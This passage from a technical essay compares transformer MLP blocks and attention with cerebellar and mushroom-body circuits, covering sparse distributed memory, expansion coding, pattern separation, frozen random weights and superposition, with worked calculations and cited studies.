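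The rule for keys also needs $v_i \cdot \delta$, the sum of the output errors weighted by the neuron's own output weights. For a granule cell to follow this rule, information about its synapses onto many Purkinje cells would have to travel back to its claws, and it is unclear how that could happen. The changes observed at these input synapses probably follow some other rule.

The transformer's $\delta$ is also much more detailed than the fly's dopamine signals. In T5-Base it has 768 entries for each token, which backpropagation calculates through all the later layers. The dopamine neurons in the fly's 15 compartments signal little more than reward or punishment.

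A trained transformer may still be closer to the brain's arrangement than the equations suggest. Oh and colleagues interrupted training, shuffled the values among the keys within each block, and resumed. The keys barely moved, while the values turned back towards those previously paired with their keys. This fits the equations, since the changes to a value depend on when its key matches. Recovering performance didn't require fully restoring the old pairs, though. The loss had fallen by nine tenths of the increase caused by the shuffle before the values were halfway to where they would settle, and in most runs they settled well short of the original directions.

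*The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, reports a comparison in which updating keys generally worked better than updating values for changing what a trained model knows. A fly instead stores a new association mainly by changing values.

### Sparse distributed memory

Kanerva's sparse distributed memory also has fixed keys and learned values. Each neuron has a set of counters and an address, which is a fixed random string of $n$ bits. To store a pattern, the memory finds every neuron whose address differs from the pattern's address in at most $d$ bits, and adds the pattern's content to that neuron's counters. To read, it finds every neuron within $d$ bits of the query, adds up their counters, and takes the majority for each bit. A pattern's content is therefore spread over many neurons, and each neuron holds a sum of many patterns. "Sparse" here refers to the tiny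 fraction of the $2^n$ possible addresses that have a neuron, not to the fraction of neurons that are active.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) maps Kanerva's sparse distributed memory onto the cerebellum. Mossy fibres carry the query, a granule cell's dendritic claws are its address, and its synapses onto Purkinje cells are its counters, with one counter for each Purkinje cell. Climbing fibres write to the counters. The match is only approximate, because an address in Kanerva's original model covers all $n$ bits and needs both positive and negative weights, while a granule cell has about four inputs, all excitatory.

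They mainly show that reading from this memory is close to attention. Attention also has keys and values, separate from those of the MLP block. It compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each token in view, and returns a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Each weight is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, q \cdot k)$, where $q$ is the query, $k$ is the key and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights concentrate on the best matches.

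To see the connection, let $b(u, w)$ be 1 if two addresses are within $d$ bits of each other and 0 otherwise. Suppose the memory has stored patterns with addresses $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and contents $c_1, c_2, \dots$. Neuron $i$, with address $k_i$, then holds $v_i = \sum_\mu b(k_i, p_\mu)\,c_\mu$, and reading with a query $x$ gives (before the majority step)

$$\sum_i b(k_i, x)\,v_i = \sum_\mu N(x, p_\mu)\,c_\mu, \qquad N(x, p_\mu) = \sum_i b(k_i, x)\,b(k_i, p_\mu).$$

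$N$ is the number of neurons within reach of both the query and the stored pattern, so patterns close to the query get the most weight. With ten-bit addresses, $d = 3$ and a neuron at each of the 1,024 possible addresses, a pattern identical to the query shares 176 neurons with it. Patterns that differ from the query in two, four, six and eight bits share 92, 50, 20 and 0. The weight roughly halves with every two bits until it reaches zero. Bricken and Pehlevan show that this decline is close to exponential for the nearest patterns in larger memories too, and attention also uses an exponential decline.

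They also checked trained translation models that normalise their queries and keys, where $\beta$ ended up between 10 and 25. These values lie between the $\beta$ that would let Kanerva's memory hold the most patterns and the $\beta$ that would suit it to noisy queries. This is fairly weak evidence, because the range between those two values is wide and its calculation assumes random patterns.

The calculation also assumes a neuron at every one of $2^{64}$ addresses. With random 64-bit addresses and the largest radius in the calculation, 15 bits, about one neuron in 82,000 is within reach of a given query. Only two or three of the 200,000 granule cells that feed a Purkinje cell in a cat would be active. A real circuit could work this way only if its inputs were far from random, or if its cells' addresses were concentrated where the inputs are.

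### One circuit, two matches

Researchers have matched the cerebellum to both attention and the MLP block, the two main parts of a transformer, and Bricken and Pehlevan interpret both as sparse distributed memories. The two matches are compatible because they correspond to the two sides of the equation above. The sum over neurons has the form of an MLP block whose keys are the granule cells' addresses. The sum over stored patterns has the form of attention. Each key there is the address of something the animal has learned, and the granule cells appear only in the count $N$.

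This double reading isn't special to the cerebellum. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) rewrites any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value memory of its training examples. For the output weights of an MLP block, each training step $t$ adds a multiple of the error signal $e_t$ times the hidden activations $h_t$. After training, the output for new activations $h$ is therefore

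$$V h = V_0 h + \sum_t e_t\,(h_t \cdot h),$$

where $V_0$ holds the starting weights and $e_t$ includes the step size and sign. This is attention without the exponential, with past activations as keys and past errors as values. Almost any circuit that learns by adjusting a linear readout can be written this way, so resembling attention in this sense tells us little about the cerebellum. The exponential weights are a more specific resemblance, but they depend on the assumptions about addresses.

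*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a thesis that includes both papers on Kanerva's model, presents the link with attention as a sign that brains and AI may use similar computational tricks. If so, the shared trick might just be storing associations as sums and retrieving them by similarity.

In a transformer, attention keeps a separate key and value for each token in the current text. It can use them after a single exposure but loses them when that text is gone. An MLP block stores what it has learned as overlapping patterns in its weights, which normally don't change while the model is in use. A fly is more like attention in that it can learn an odour in one trial, but it stores the result in overlapping synapses, more like an MLP block.

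### Learning one thing after another

An animal has to learn new things without losing old ones. An ordinary neural network trained on one task and then another tends to forget the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Bricken and colleagues built Kanerva's sparse distributed memory into an MLP with learned keys to test whether it would forget less.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, divided into five pairs of classes. A frozen network converted each image into 256 numbers. Each model had a single hidden layer and was first trained on a larger set of images. It then trained on the five pairs in turn, and was finally tested on choosing the correct class for each image from all ten. The table gives results with 10,000 hidden neurons. EWC and MAS are methods that discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

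| Model | Keys | Active neurons | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | Learned | No limit | 21% |
| EWC | Learned, with protection | No limit | 65% |
| MAS | Learned, with protection | No limit | 67% |
| Modified MLP | Learned | 10 | 71% |
| Mushroom body model | Fixed | 32 | 82% |
| Modified MLP with EWC | Learned, with protection | 10 | 86% |
| Trained on all classes at once | – | – | 93% |

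The ordinary network's 21% is about what it would score if it could still classify only the last two classes. In the modified MLP, only the ten most active neurons can change for each image, so most of the network keeps what it learned earlier.

Limiting the number of active neurons wasn't enough by itself to protect against forgetting. With 1,000 hidden neurons, the modified MLP scored 63%, but this fell to 20% without normalised weights and inputs, or with a trainable offset for each neuron. The limit was still ten active neurons, a coding level of 1%, but a few neurons with large weights or offsets were active for almost every input, so each new task overwrote them. Protection from forgetting therefore depends on different inputs activating different neurons, which the coding level doesn't measure. Allowing negative weights lowered accuracy only to 57%.

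Another group's mushroom body model, whose keys never change, did better than the modified MLP. This suggests that fixed keys have an advantage. If learning can't change which neurons respond to an old input, new learning can damage the old memory only through shared values. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed keys, because the mushroom body model also has sparse input weights and trained on each pair of classes for one pass instead of 2,000. With 1,000 neurons and only one active at a time, the modified MLP matched it at 70%. But adding EWC, which restrains changes to the weights, raised the modified MLP's score from 71% to 86% in the larger version, which also suggests that keeping old weights stable helps.

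Many fixed random keys may never match a real input, whereas learned keys can move to where the data are. Learning the keys suits a language model, which is trained on all kinds of text mixed together and so has less need to protect old memories from new ones. But learned keys need fairly stable inputs. When Bricken and colleagues trained their modified layers inside a deeper image network, many neurons went permanently silent and the model forgot earlier tasks. They think this happened because the layers' inputs kept changing as the rest of the network learned. The inputs to every MLP block in a transformer also change in this way during training.

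## What a wider layer buys

Theorists explain the wide layers of the cerebellum and the mushroom body as a way to make learning easier for the neurons that receive their output. If each unit fires only for its own combination of inputs, similar inputs activate fairly different sets of units, and a simple readout can learn to respond to them differently. These theories also predict that few units should be active for sorting arbitrary patterns into categories, and many more for controlling smooth movements. Most of the theories assume that the input weights are random and fixed, whereas a transformer learns its input weights. It is unclear how much of the explanation applies to transformers, and the most direct test seems not to have been done.

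### Why the layer needs a nonlinearity

Suppose an animal should respond only when exactly one of two signals is on. A single readout neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold $t$ can't do this. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each exceed $t$ for either signal alone to trigger a response, and $t$ can't be negative because the neuron must stay silent when both signals are off. But then $w_1 + w_2$ also exceeds $t$, so the neuron responds when both are on.

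Adding more units between the signals and the readout doesn't help if those units are linear. If the wide layer computes $Kx$ and the readout has weights $w$, the result is

$$w \cdot (Kx) = (K^{\top} w)\cdot x,$$

which is just another weighted sum of the original inputs. A linear map also can't raise the rank of a set of inputs, meaning the number of independent directions they span. The 3,072 dot products in a T5-Base block span at most 768 directions, the same as the block's input.

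A single nonlinear unit solves the problem. Let $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is above zero only when both signals are on. The sum $x_1 + x_2 - 2h$ is 1 when exactly one signal is on and 0 otherwise. A layer with many random nonlinear units will probably contain some that help with almost any such problem, so the animal doesn't need to know in advance which combinations will matter.

### How a threshold separates similar inputs

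Pattern separation means making the responses to similar inputs less alike. To see how much a threshold contributes to this, consider two inputs, A and B, and many units with random input weights. A unit's drive is the weighted sum it receives, and the unit is on if its drive exceeds a threshold. Suppose the drives from A and from B each follow a bell curve across the units, with a correlation of 0.5 between them.

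If the threshold equals the average drive, half of the units are on for each input. The share that is on for both is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(0.5)}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{3},$$

compared with a quarter if the inputs were unrelated. For a coding level $f$ and a share $p$ of units that are on for both inputs, the correlation between the two on/off patterns is

$$c = \frac{p - f^2}{f(1-f)} .$$

With $f = 1/2$ and $p = 1/3$, this gives $c = 1/3$. The threshold alone has reduced the correlation from 0.5 to 0.33.

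Raising the threshold to 1.645 standard deviations above the average leaves 5% of the units on. Integrating the bivariate normal distribution above this threshold gives $p = 0.0122$, so the correlation is $(0.0122 - 0.0025)/0.0475 = 0.20$. About a quarter of the units that respond to A now also respond to B, compared with two-thirds when half of the units are on.

The table adds a coding level of 1% and a second pair of inputs, whose drives have a correlation of 0.8.

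| Units on for each input | Correlation of the codes when drives correlate at 0.5 | Correlation of the codes when drives correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.37 |

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of units, so a wider layer has the same expected correlations as a narrower one, with less random variation around them. Width matters because it makes a low coding level practical. At a coding level of 5%, a layer of 40 units has only two active, and losing one would remove half of the active units. A layer of 2,000 has 100 active, so losing one would remove only 1% of them.

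### Separation also amplifies noise

The last column of the table shows a drawback. The threshold separates inputs whose drives have a correlation of 0.8, whether they come from two different odours or from the same odour on two occasions with some noise.

Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, studied what this means for learning in a model where inputs come in clusters. Each cluster represents one stimulus, and the spread within it is noise. They found that expansion through random weights amplifies this noise, and does so more for sparser codes.

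In a lecture on this work, Sompolinsky measured noise on a scale from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for unrelated ones, and showed that a single random layer increased noise from 0.2 to 0.6. Noise on this scale is one minus the correlation, so we can check his result against the table. Noise of 0.2 becomes 0.41 with half of the units on, 0.53 with 5% on and 0.63 with 1% on.

The best coding level is therefore a compromise between separating different stimuli and keeping noisy versions of the same stimulus together. In the lecture's simulations, the readout made many errors when the code was extremely sparse, the fewest at an intermediate level, and slightly more when it was denser. Widening the layer helped, but with noisy inputs the error levelled off above zero however many units the layer had, which surprised Sompolinsky and his colleagues. The calculation above suggests that this happens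 because extra random units don't change the expected overlap between patterns.

Learned input weights do much better. Babadi and Sompolinsky assigned each cluster a random sparse set of units and strengthened the weights from the cluster's typical input to those units. In symbols, if $s^\mu$ is the centre of cluster $\mu$ and $r^\mu$ is the set of units assigned to it, then

$$K_{ij} \propto \sum_\mu r_i^\mu\, s_j^\mu .$$

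This Hebbian rule strengthens connections between units that are active together. A noisy version of an input now tends to activate the same units as the original. With 1% of the units active, the noise almost disappeared, and the codes for different clusters overlapped barely more than random patterns would. Sparse coding amplifies noise when the weights are random but suppresses it when they reflect the structure of the inputs. Applying the rule requires knowing which inputs belong together, but it doesn't require labels.

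### Counting dimensions

A common summary of how well a layer separates patterns in general is its dimension,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the layer's activity along one of a set of perpendicular directions (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). This measure is also called the participation ratio. Like effective rank, it equals the number of directions when their variances are all equal and falls towards 1 when one variance dominates. A readout can usually learn more arbitrary associations from a layer with a higher dimension.

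The formula also shows why widening a layer brings diminishing returns. Suppose all $M$ units have the same variance, and let $r^2$ be the average squared correlation between two different units across inputs. Then

$$d = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\,r^2},$$

which can never exceed $1/r^2$. If $r^2$ is 0.001, a layer of 1,000 units has a dimension of about 500, but a layer of 10,000 has only about 909. Beyond that point, making the units less alike raises the dimension more than adding units does. Lowering the coding level is one way to make them less alike.

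The activity of a wide nonlinear layer still reflects its small number of inputs. In one of Sompolinsky's examples, 100 inputs feed 1,000 units with a high threshold. The activity extends along all 1,000 directions, but it varies most along 100 of them. Xie and colleagues report that in earlier models of the cerebellum, the dimension of the activity stops growing at about 30 granule cells per mossy fibre, close to the ratio in the cat.

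The number of inputs per unit also affects how alike the units are. Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, calculated the number that gives the highest dimension. Their results match anatomists' counts of about four inputs per granule cell and seven per Kenyon cell. If each Kenyon cell sampled just one of the fly's 51 glomeruli, there could be only 51 kinds of Kenyon cell, but there are about 116 million ways to choose seven different glomeruli. If the total number of synapses is fixed, more inputs per cell means fewer cells. A circuit with 10,000 synapses could have 2,500 cells with four inputs each or 100 cells with 100 each.

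Billings and colleagues reached a similar answer for granule cells by asking how much information is kept in the expansion. They argue that good pattern separation requires a code that is sparser and has more dimensions than the input, without losing information. Their model has 176 rosettes and 509 granule cells, and in one version each cell fires if at least three-quarters of its inputs are active. When 30% of the mossy fibres were active, cells with 20 inputs gave a much sparser code than cells with three, but most of the information was lost. If the inputs are independent, a cell with three inputs needs all three and fires 2.7% of the time, so about 14 of the 509 cells are active. A cell with 20 inputs needs 15 and fires about 0.004% of the time, so the whole layer is nearly always silent and can't distinguish one input from another.

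However, Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also found that dense wiring becomes better than sparse wiring when supervised learning can change the input synapses. Transformers meet this condition, because each hidden neuron has learned weights for every input channel. The brain's sparse wiring and the transformer's dense wiring may therefore each suit how that system learns.

### Sparse codes for categories, dense codes for movement

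Until recently, most of these theories judged a layer by one kind of task, which was to sort random patterns into two arbitrary categories. Xie and colleagues asked what happens with other tasks, partly because recordings had shown denser activity in granule cells than the classic theories predicted. Their model has random input weights $J$, a threshold $\theta$ that sets the coding level, and a trained linear readout $w$:

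$$h(x) = \text{ReLU}(Jx - \theta), \qquad \hat{f}(x) = w \cdot h(x).$$

In the first task, the network learned to sort 1,000 random patterns, each with 50 variables, into random categories, and then classified noisy versions of them. It made the fewest errors when fewer than 10% of its 10,000 units were active. This remained true when Xie and colleagues varied the number of patterns, the noise and the number of variables.

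In the second task, the network saw 30 examples of a continuous quantity that depended on three variables, then had to predict it for new inputs. The targets differed in how quickly they changed with the inputs, and for slowly changing targets the best coding level was much higher than 10%. The effect was strongest when there were few examples.

To explain the difference, Xie and colleagues use the overlap between the layer's responses to two inputs, which they call the kernel:

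$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{M}\, h(x)\cdot h(x').$$

A readout fitted to examples $x_1, \dots, x_P$ by least squares (with the smallest weights that fit) makes predictions of the form

$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_\mu \alpha_\mu\, K(x, x_\mu),$$

so each example influences the prediction for a new input in proportion to their overlap. With a sparse code, the overlap falls off steeply and each example affects only very similar inputs. This is helpful when neighbouring patterns can belong to different categories. With a dense code, each example also affects more distant inputs. If a push of one strength moves the hand 10 cm and a slightly stronger push moves it 12 cm, a push in between probably moves it about 11 cm, and the network should use both examples to predict this.

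Xie and colleagues make this precise by splitting both the kernel and the target into components, from slowly varying to quickly varying, much as one can split a sound into low and high frequencies. If $c_\alpha$ is the amount of component $\alpha$ in the target and $\lambda_\alpha$ is its weight in the kernel, the error on new inputs is

$$\text{error} = C_1 \sum_\alpha \left(\frac{c_\alpha}{C_2 + \lambda_\alpha}\right)^2,$$

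where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the same for every component. (These $\lambda_\alpha$ are not the variances in the dimension formula.) A component with a large weight adds little error. Denser codes put relatively more weight on the slow components and sparser codes put more on the fast ones, so the best coding level depends on what the target contains. A higher dimension therefore doesn't always mean better learning. Lowering the coding level raised the dimension in this model, but made slowly changing targets harder to learn.

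They then modelled four real systems:

- For a two-jointed arm, the network received the joints' angles, speeds and torques and predicted how far the hand would move in 0.2 seconds. It did best with a much denser code than for random categories.
- For the fly's mushroom body, with seven inputs per Kenyon cell, the best coding level for sorting odours into good and bad was under 10%, in line with the recordings.
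- Some electric fish have a structure like the cerebellum that cancels the signals the fish itself produces. Performance improved up to a fairly high coding level and then levelled off, near the level estimated from the fish's own cells.
- For the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns, a wide range of coding levels worked well, including sparse ones.

The results held when each unit had only four excitatory inputs instead of a weight for every channel, as long as each mossy fibre carried a mixture of variables. Sparse wiring made performance much worse when each fibre carried only one variable. Other features of the circuit seem to suit all the tasks. With enough examples, performance kept improving as the expansion ratio approached that found in the cat, even for inputs with only three underlying variables.

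Two results fit the part of the theory about categories. Lin and colleagues found odour-learning problems when they blocked APL, and in a mouse experiment that Xie and colleagues cite, blocking inhibition made the granule cell code denser and impaired learning to blink at a warning signal. Neither experiment tests the newer prediction, that making granule cell activity sparser would impair smooth movement. The match with the fish is encouraging, but coding levels might differ between circuits for reasons unrelated to learning, such as the energy that spikes use. The theory also assumes a readout with the best possible weights, although Xie and colleagues found that the best coding level still depended on the task when they used a more realistic learning rule.

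### Which assumptions hold in a transformer

Dense wiring is probably the least important difference, since Xie and colleagues got similar results whether each unit received four inputs or all of them. Learning the input weights matters much more. In their model, the weights are random and only the threshold varies, so the coding level determines the kernel. A transformer can change the overlap between two inputs by changing its input weights $K$, without changing how many hidden neurons are active. We therefore can't infer that T5-Base, which activates 2.7% of its neurons, is better suited to arbitrary categories than a gated model that uses half of its neurons.

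Learned weights may also explain how transformers manage with an expansion ratio of only three or four. Training can give every hidden neuron a useful combination of inputs, whereas a random layer has to include units for combinations that may never matter. Bae, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellum as a kernel machine*, compared the two approaches in small simulations. They gave a network 5, 20 or 100 hidden units, each tuned to a chosen input pattern, and tried six ways of choosing the patterns. The tuned networks mostly classified inputs better than one with random weights, though random weights ranked a close second with only five units and half of the input dimensions irrelevant. The tuned units also had a different response curve from the random ones, so tuning may not account for the whole advantage.

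The readout also differs, because a Purkinje cell produces one output, while a T5-Base block produces 768 from the same hidden layer. If the best coding level depends on the target, no single level will be best for all 768. Some of what a language model learns is arbitrary, such as which city is a country's capital, and some is probably smoother, such as how formal a text is.

The residual stream carries the input past the block, so later layers can also read any weighted sum of the input without using the hidden neurons. The block may therefore mostly compute nonlinear functions of the input. By the reasoning of Xie and colleagues, a sparse code might suit these functions better if they are more strongly nonlinear. This is speculative, and the sparsity of transformers isn't good evidence for it, because models trained on random pixels also become sparse. The block's output has only 768 dimensions,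 so any separation the hidden layer achieves also has to fit into those.

A transformer has many wide layers in sequence. Sompolinsky showed that stacking random layers works badly because each one amplifies the noise left by the one before. At a coding level of 5%, the correlation between two noisy versions of an input falls from 0.8 to 0.47 after one layer and to about 0.2 after two. Eventually, a noisy version of an input becomes indistinguishable from an unrelated input. With Hebbian weights, the noise shrank towards zero over several layers, even when the first layer increased it. A stack of learned layers also outperformed a single, infinitely wide layer trained with the same rule. Transformers differ from both models because each block adds to its input instead of replacing it, but the result suggests that theories of one random layer are a poor guide to deep networks.

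### Dimension inside MLP blocks

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on Python code and used the participation ratio to measure the dimension of the hidden neurons' activity before and after the nonlinearity. The dimension was higher afterwards throughout training, with both GELU and ReLU. Most of the variance was in a few directions before the nonlinearity and was more evenly spread after it.

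One would expect this effect if the nonlinearity in a transformer does some of what a threshold does in the brain. But the participation ratio can rise either because the nonlinearity adds new directions, which a linear map can't do, or because it evens out the variance among existing ones, which a linear map could do. The comparison also starts from the dot products $Kx$ rather than the block's input $x$, so it doesn't measure the effect of the whole expansion. Nor does it test for pattern separation, which means that similar inputs end up with less overlap.

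The results for GELU and ReLU also fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory. In the brain models, sparser codes have higher dimension, but GELU, which rarely gives exact zeros, ended up with a higher participation ratio than ReLU. The GELU model also predicted text better. The two functions differ in more than the number of zeros, though, so this is only a hint that the relationship is different when the input weights are learned.

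In an earlier paper, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, the same two researchers (Jha and Reagen, 2025) varied the width directly. They trained gated models in three sizes, from 70 to 250 million parameters, with expansion ratios from one to eight. The participation ratio grew roughly as the width to the power of 0.44, 0.60 and 0.41 in the three sizes. At these rates, doubling the width multiplies the participation ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5, and raising the expansion ratio from one to eight multiplies it by 2.3 to 3.5. The fits are loose, especially for the smallest and largest models, where width explains only about a quarter of the variation.

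A second measure, based on entropy and closely related to effective rank, grew almost in proportion to the width. It gives more weight to low-variance directions than the first measure does, so Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a block mostly adds such directions. They suggest that many blocks are wider than they need to be.

That conclusion depends on how useful the low-variance directions are. A feature that appears in one token in a million adds very little variance, even if it is important when it appears. If a model uses its extra width for rare features, the participation ratio would barely increase.

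### Freezing the weights

The most direct test of whether expansion itself helps a transformer would be to fix the input weights of its MLP blocks at random values, as in the theories of the brain, and train everything else. Several groups have frozen MLP weights, but none of their experiments quite matches this design.

*Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) describes translation models in which the whole MLP block, up to 48% of the parameters, keeps its random starting weights. These models remained competitive with fully trained ones. The experiments also suggest that training attention can partly make up for not training the MLP block, and vice versa. The good performance with a frozen block may therefore come more from attention than from random expansion.

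*Is the Number of Trainable Parameters All That Actually Matters?* (2021) reports a less favourable result. The study replaced some entire decoder layers, including their attention, with frozen random MLPs. Even if the random weights required no compute, these models did only as well as models with the same number of trainable parameters and no random ones, so the random units added nothing in this setting. But the random units' output weights were also random, so only later layers could learn to use what the units had computed. A Purkinje cell or a mushroom body output neuron, by contrast, learns how to weight each unit it reads.

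More recent studies don't separate input weights from output weights either. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) includes a Llama-style model with all three matrices of each gated MLP block frozen at their starting values. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) trains the attention layer of a one-layer transformer to use a frozen MLP block, but that block already stores a set of facts, so its weights are far from random.

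There seems to be no published experiment that freezes only the input weights of a transformer's MLP blocks at random values, trains the output weights, and varies both the width and the coding level. In a plain block, this would leave half of the weights trainable, so a fair test would compare the frozen block with a fully trained one of half the width. If much of the benefit of width comes from random expansion, the performance lost by freezing should shrink quickly as the layer gets wider, and an expansion ratio of about 30 might nearly eliminate it. If most of the benefit comes from learned combinations, a random layer would need to be far wider than that to match a trained one.

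## Whether a sparse hidden layer holds features in superposition

A language model's residual stream very probably holds features in superposition, because it has to carry the output of every layer in relatively few dimensions. Researchers disagree about whether the MLP's hidden layer does too. In theory, a layer can compute far more features than it has neurons, but doing so adds noise, and there is little direct evidence that trained language models do it. Superposition depends on how rarely features occur, not on how few neurons are active, so a low coding level doesn't show whether the hidden layer uses it.

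### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of $n$ features into a smaller number of dimensions and then rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $h$ is the compressed version, and $x'$ is the network's reconstruction of $x$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. In the artificial data, each feature is zero with probability $S$, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

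The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can give the whole dimension to the first feature and ignore the second, or it can share the dimension by setting $W = (1, -1)$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If it shares the dimension and only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both correct. But if the second feature is also present, with a value of 0.3, then $h$ is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.3. This error is called interference.

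Sharing is worthwhile if the two features rarely occur together. If each is present with probability $p = 1 - S$, the average squared errors work out as

$$\text{ignoring one feature: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad \text{sharing: } \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

Sharing has about a nineteenth of the error of not sharing when each feature is present 5% of the time, but four times the error when both are always present. If each feature is present with probability $p$, sharing has the lower error when $p$ is below $4/7$. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches when they trained networks on features of varying sparsity and importance.

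The ReLU is essential. Without it, the second output in the first example would be −0.8 instead of 0. A network with no nonlinearity never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps only the most important ones.

When a network represents five equally important features in two dimensions, and each feature is present 5% of the time, the feature directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength raises the reading for each neighbour by about 0.31. The network learns a slightly negative offset $b$, which removes some of this interference.

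These networks apply no nonlinearity to $h$, so rotating $h$ and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged. That makes $h$ a better model of the residual stream than of hidden neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to $h$, the features lined up with neurons. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features instead of one. But rebuilding a list doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, and where possible the networks kept neurons in the positive range, where ReLU changes nothing. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about layers that need their nonlinearity.

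### Rare features and inactive neurons

Feature sparsity describes the data, and activation sparsity describes how the layer responds to it. Either can be high when the other is low.

Suppose a layer the size of T5-Base's, with 3,072 hidden neurons, represents 10,000 features. Each feature is present in one token out of 10,000, so a token has one feature on average. If each feature activates a random half of the neurons, a token with one feature has a coding level of 50%, so activation sparsity is 50% even though feature sparsity is 99.99%.

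Now suppose that the layer represents only ten features, each present in 90% of tokens and each with its own neuron, and that the other 3,062 neurons are always silent. About nine neurons are active per token, so activation sparsity is 99.7%, but feature sparsity is only 10%. This layer has no superposition, and none is necessary because there are far more neurons than features.

The 83 active neurons in T5-Base could represent 83 features with one neuron each, or eight features with about ten neurons each. The sparsity could also have little to do with features, since Vision Transformers trained on random pixels became sparse too.

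### Where a transformer runs out of room

Superposition represents more features than there are dimensions, whereas expansion coding spreads inputs over a larger number of neurons. In one of their larger experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave a model 400 features to represent in 30 dimensions. The fly's mushroom body spreads input from 51 glomeruli over about 2,000 Kenyon cells. An MLP block does some of both. T5-Base, for example, expands 768 dimensions to 3,072 hidden neurons, then compresses the result back to 768.

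The residual stream has much less room for each feature than a single block suggests, because many blocks write to the same stream. T5-Base has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the output, each with 12 blocks and its own residual stream. The 12 blocks in each half have 36,864 hidden neurons, or 48 for each dimension of their stream, and attention and the tokens themselves also take up room there. Later layers can remove what earlier ones wrote, so not all of this has to be in the stream at once. But even if every hidden neuron computed just one feature, with no superposition in any hidden layer, the residual stream would still have far more features than dimensions.

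Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list from a few measurements, gives an idea of how much could fit. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are present at once, the number of dimensions needed is roughly

$$k \log(n/k),$$

up to a constant that depends on the method of recovery. Take the constant to be one and use natural logarithms. With a million possible features and 50 present, the formula gives 495 dimensions, well within T5-Base's 768. Ten million possible features would need only 610. But 100 present features out of a million would need 921, which is too many. Adding more rare features is cheap, and having more of them present at once is expensive.

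The methods that come close to this limit solve an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a hidden neuron takes one dot product and applies a threshold. Its limit is much lower. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.036, so if $k$ other features are present at full strength, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/768}$. A detector with a threshold of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, behaves as follows when there are a million possible features:

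| Features present | Typical interference | False detections among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | fewer than 1 |
| 20 | 0.16 | about 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.26 | about 25,000 |

Simple thresholds therefore work for only about eight features at once, whereas the formula gives about 80. Training can improve on random directions, for example by giving nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together. Still, the calculation shows why interference could be a serious problem even if features were packed only in the residual stream.

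### Computing more features than there are neurons

Storing features is easier than computing new ones from them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU, and concluded that networks can compute in superposition. They suggested that real models may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that the computation in such early toy models is largely trivial. The hidden layer is also smaller than the input, which makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from computation merely squeezed into too few neurons.

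*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder task, in which the layer receives a list of features that are each on or off and has to detect every pair that is on together. One ReLU neuron can detect one pair, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one neuron per pair would need that many neurons.

Their alternative connects each neuron to a random set of features, with a weight of 1 for each feature and an offset of −1. The neuron is therefore active only when at least two features in its set are on. To detect a particular pair, one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose sets include both features.

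For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to a random tenth of the 1,000 features, and three features are on. About 100 neurons are connected to both features in any given pair. On average, their mean activation is 1.1 if both features are on, 0.2 if only one is, and 0.03 if neither is. These values are easy to tell apart, so 10,000 neurons can detect about half a million pairs without a separate neuron for each. About 2.8% of the neurons are active, nearly the same as in T5-Base, yet each neuron helps to detect about 5,000 pairs.

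Hänni and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons can grow roughly as $m^{2/3}$ for $m$ features, even when the input features are themselves in superposition. The simplest version of their proof, for inputs that are not in superposition, uses a number of neurons proportional to $(\log m)^8$. For 1,000 features this factor is about five million, ten times as many as one neuron for each pair of features. The theorem is about growth as the number of features becomes very large, so it doesn't guarantee savings at the size of a real MLP block.

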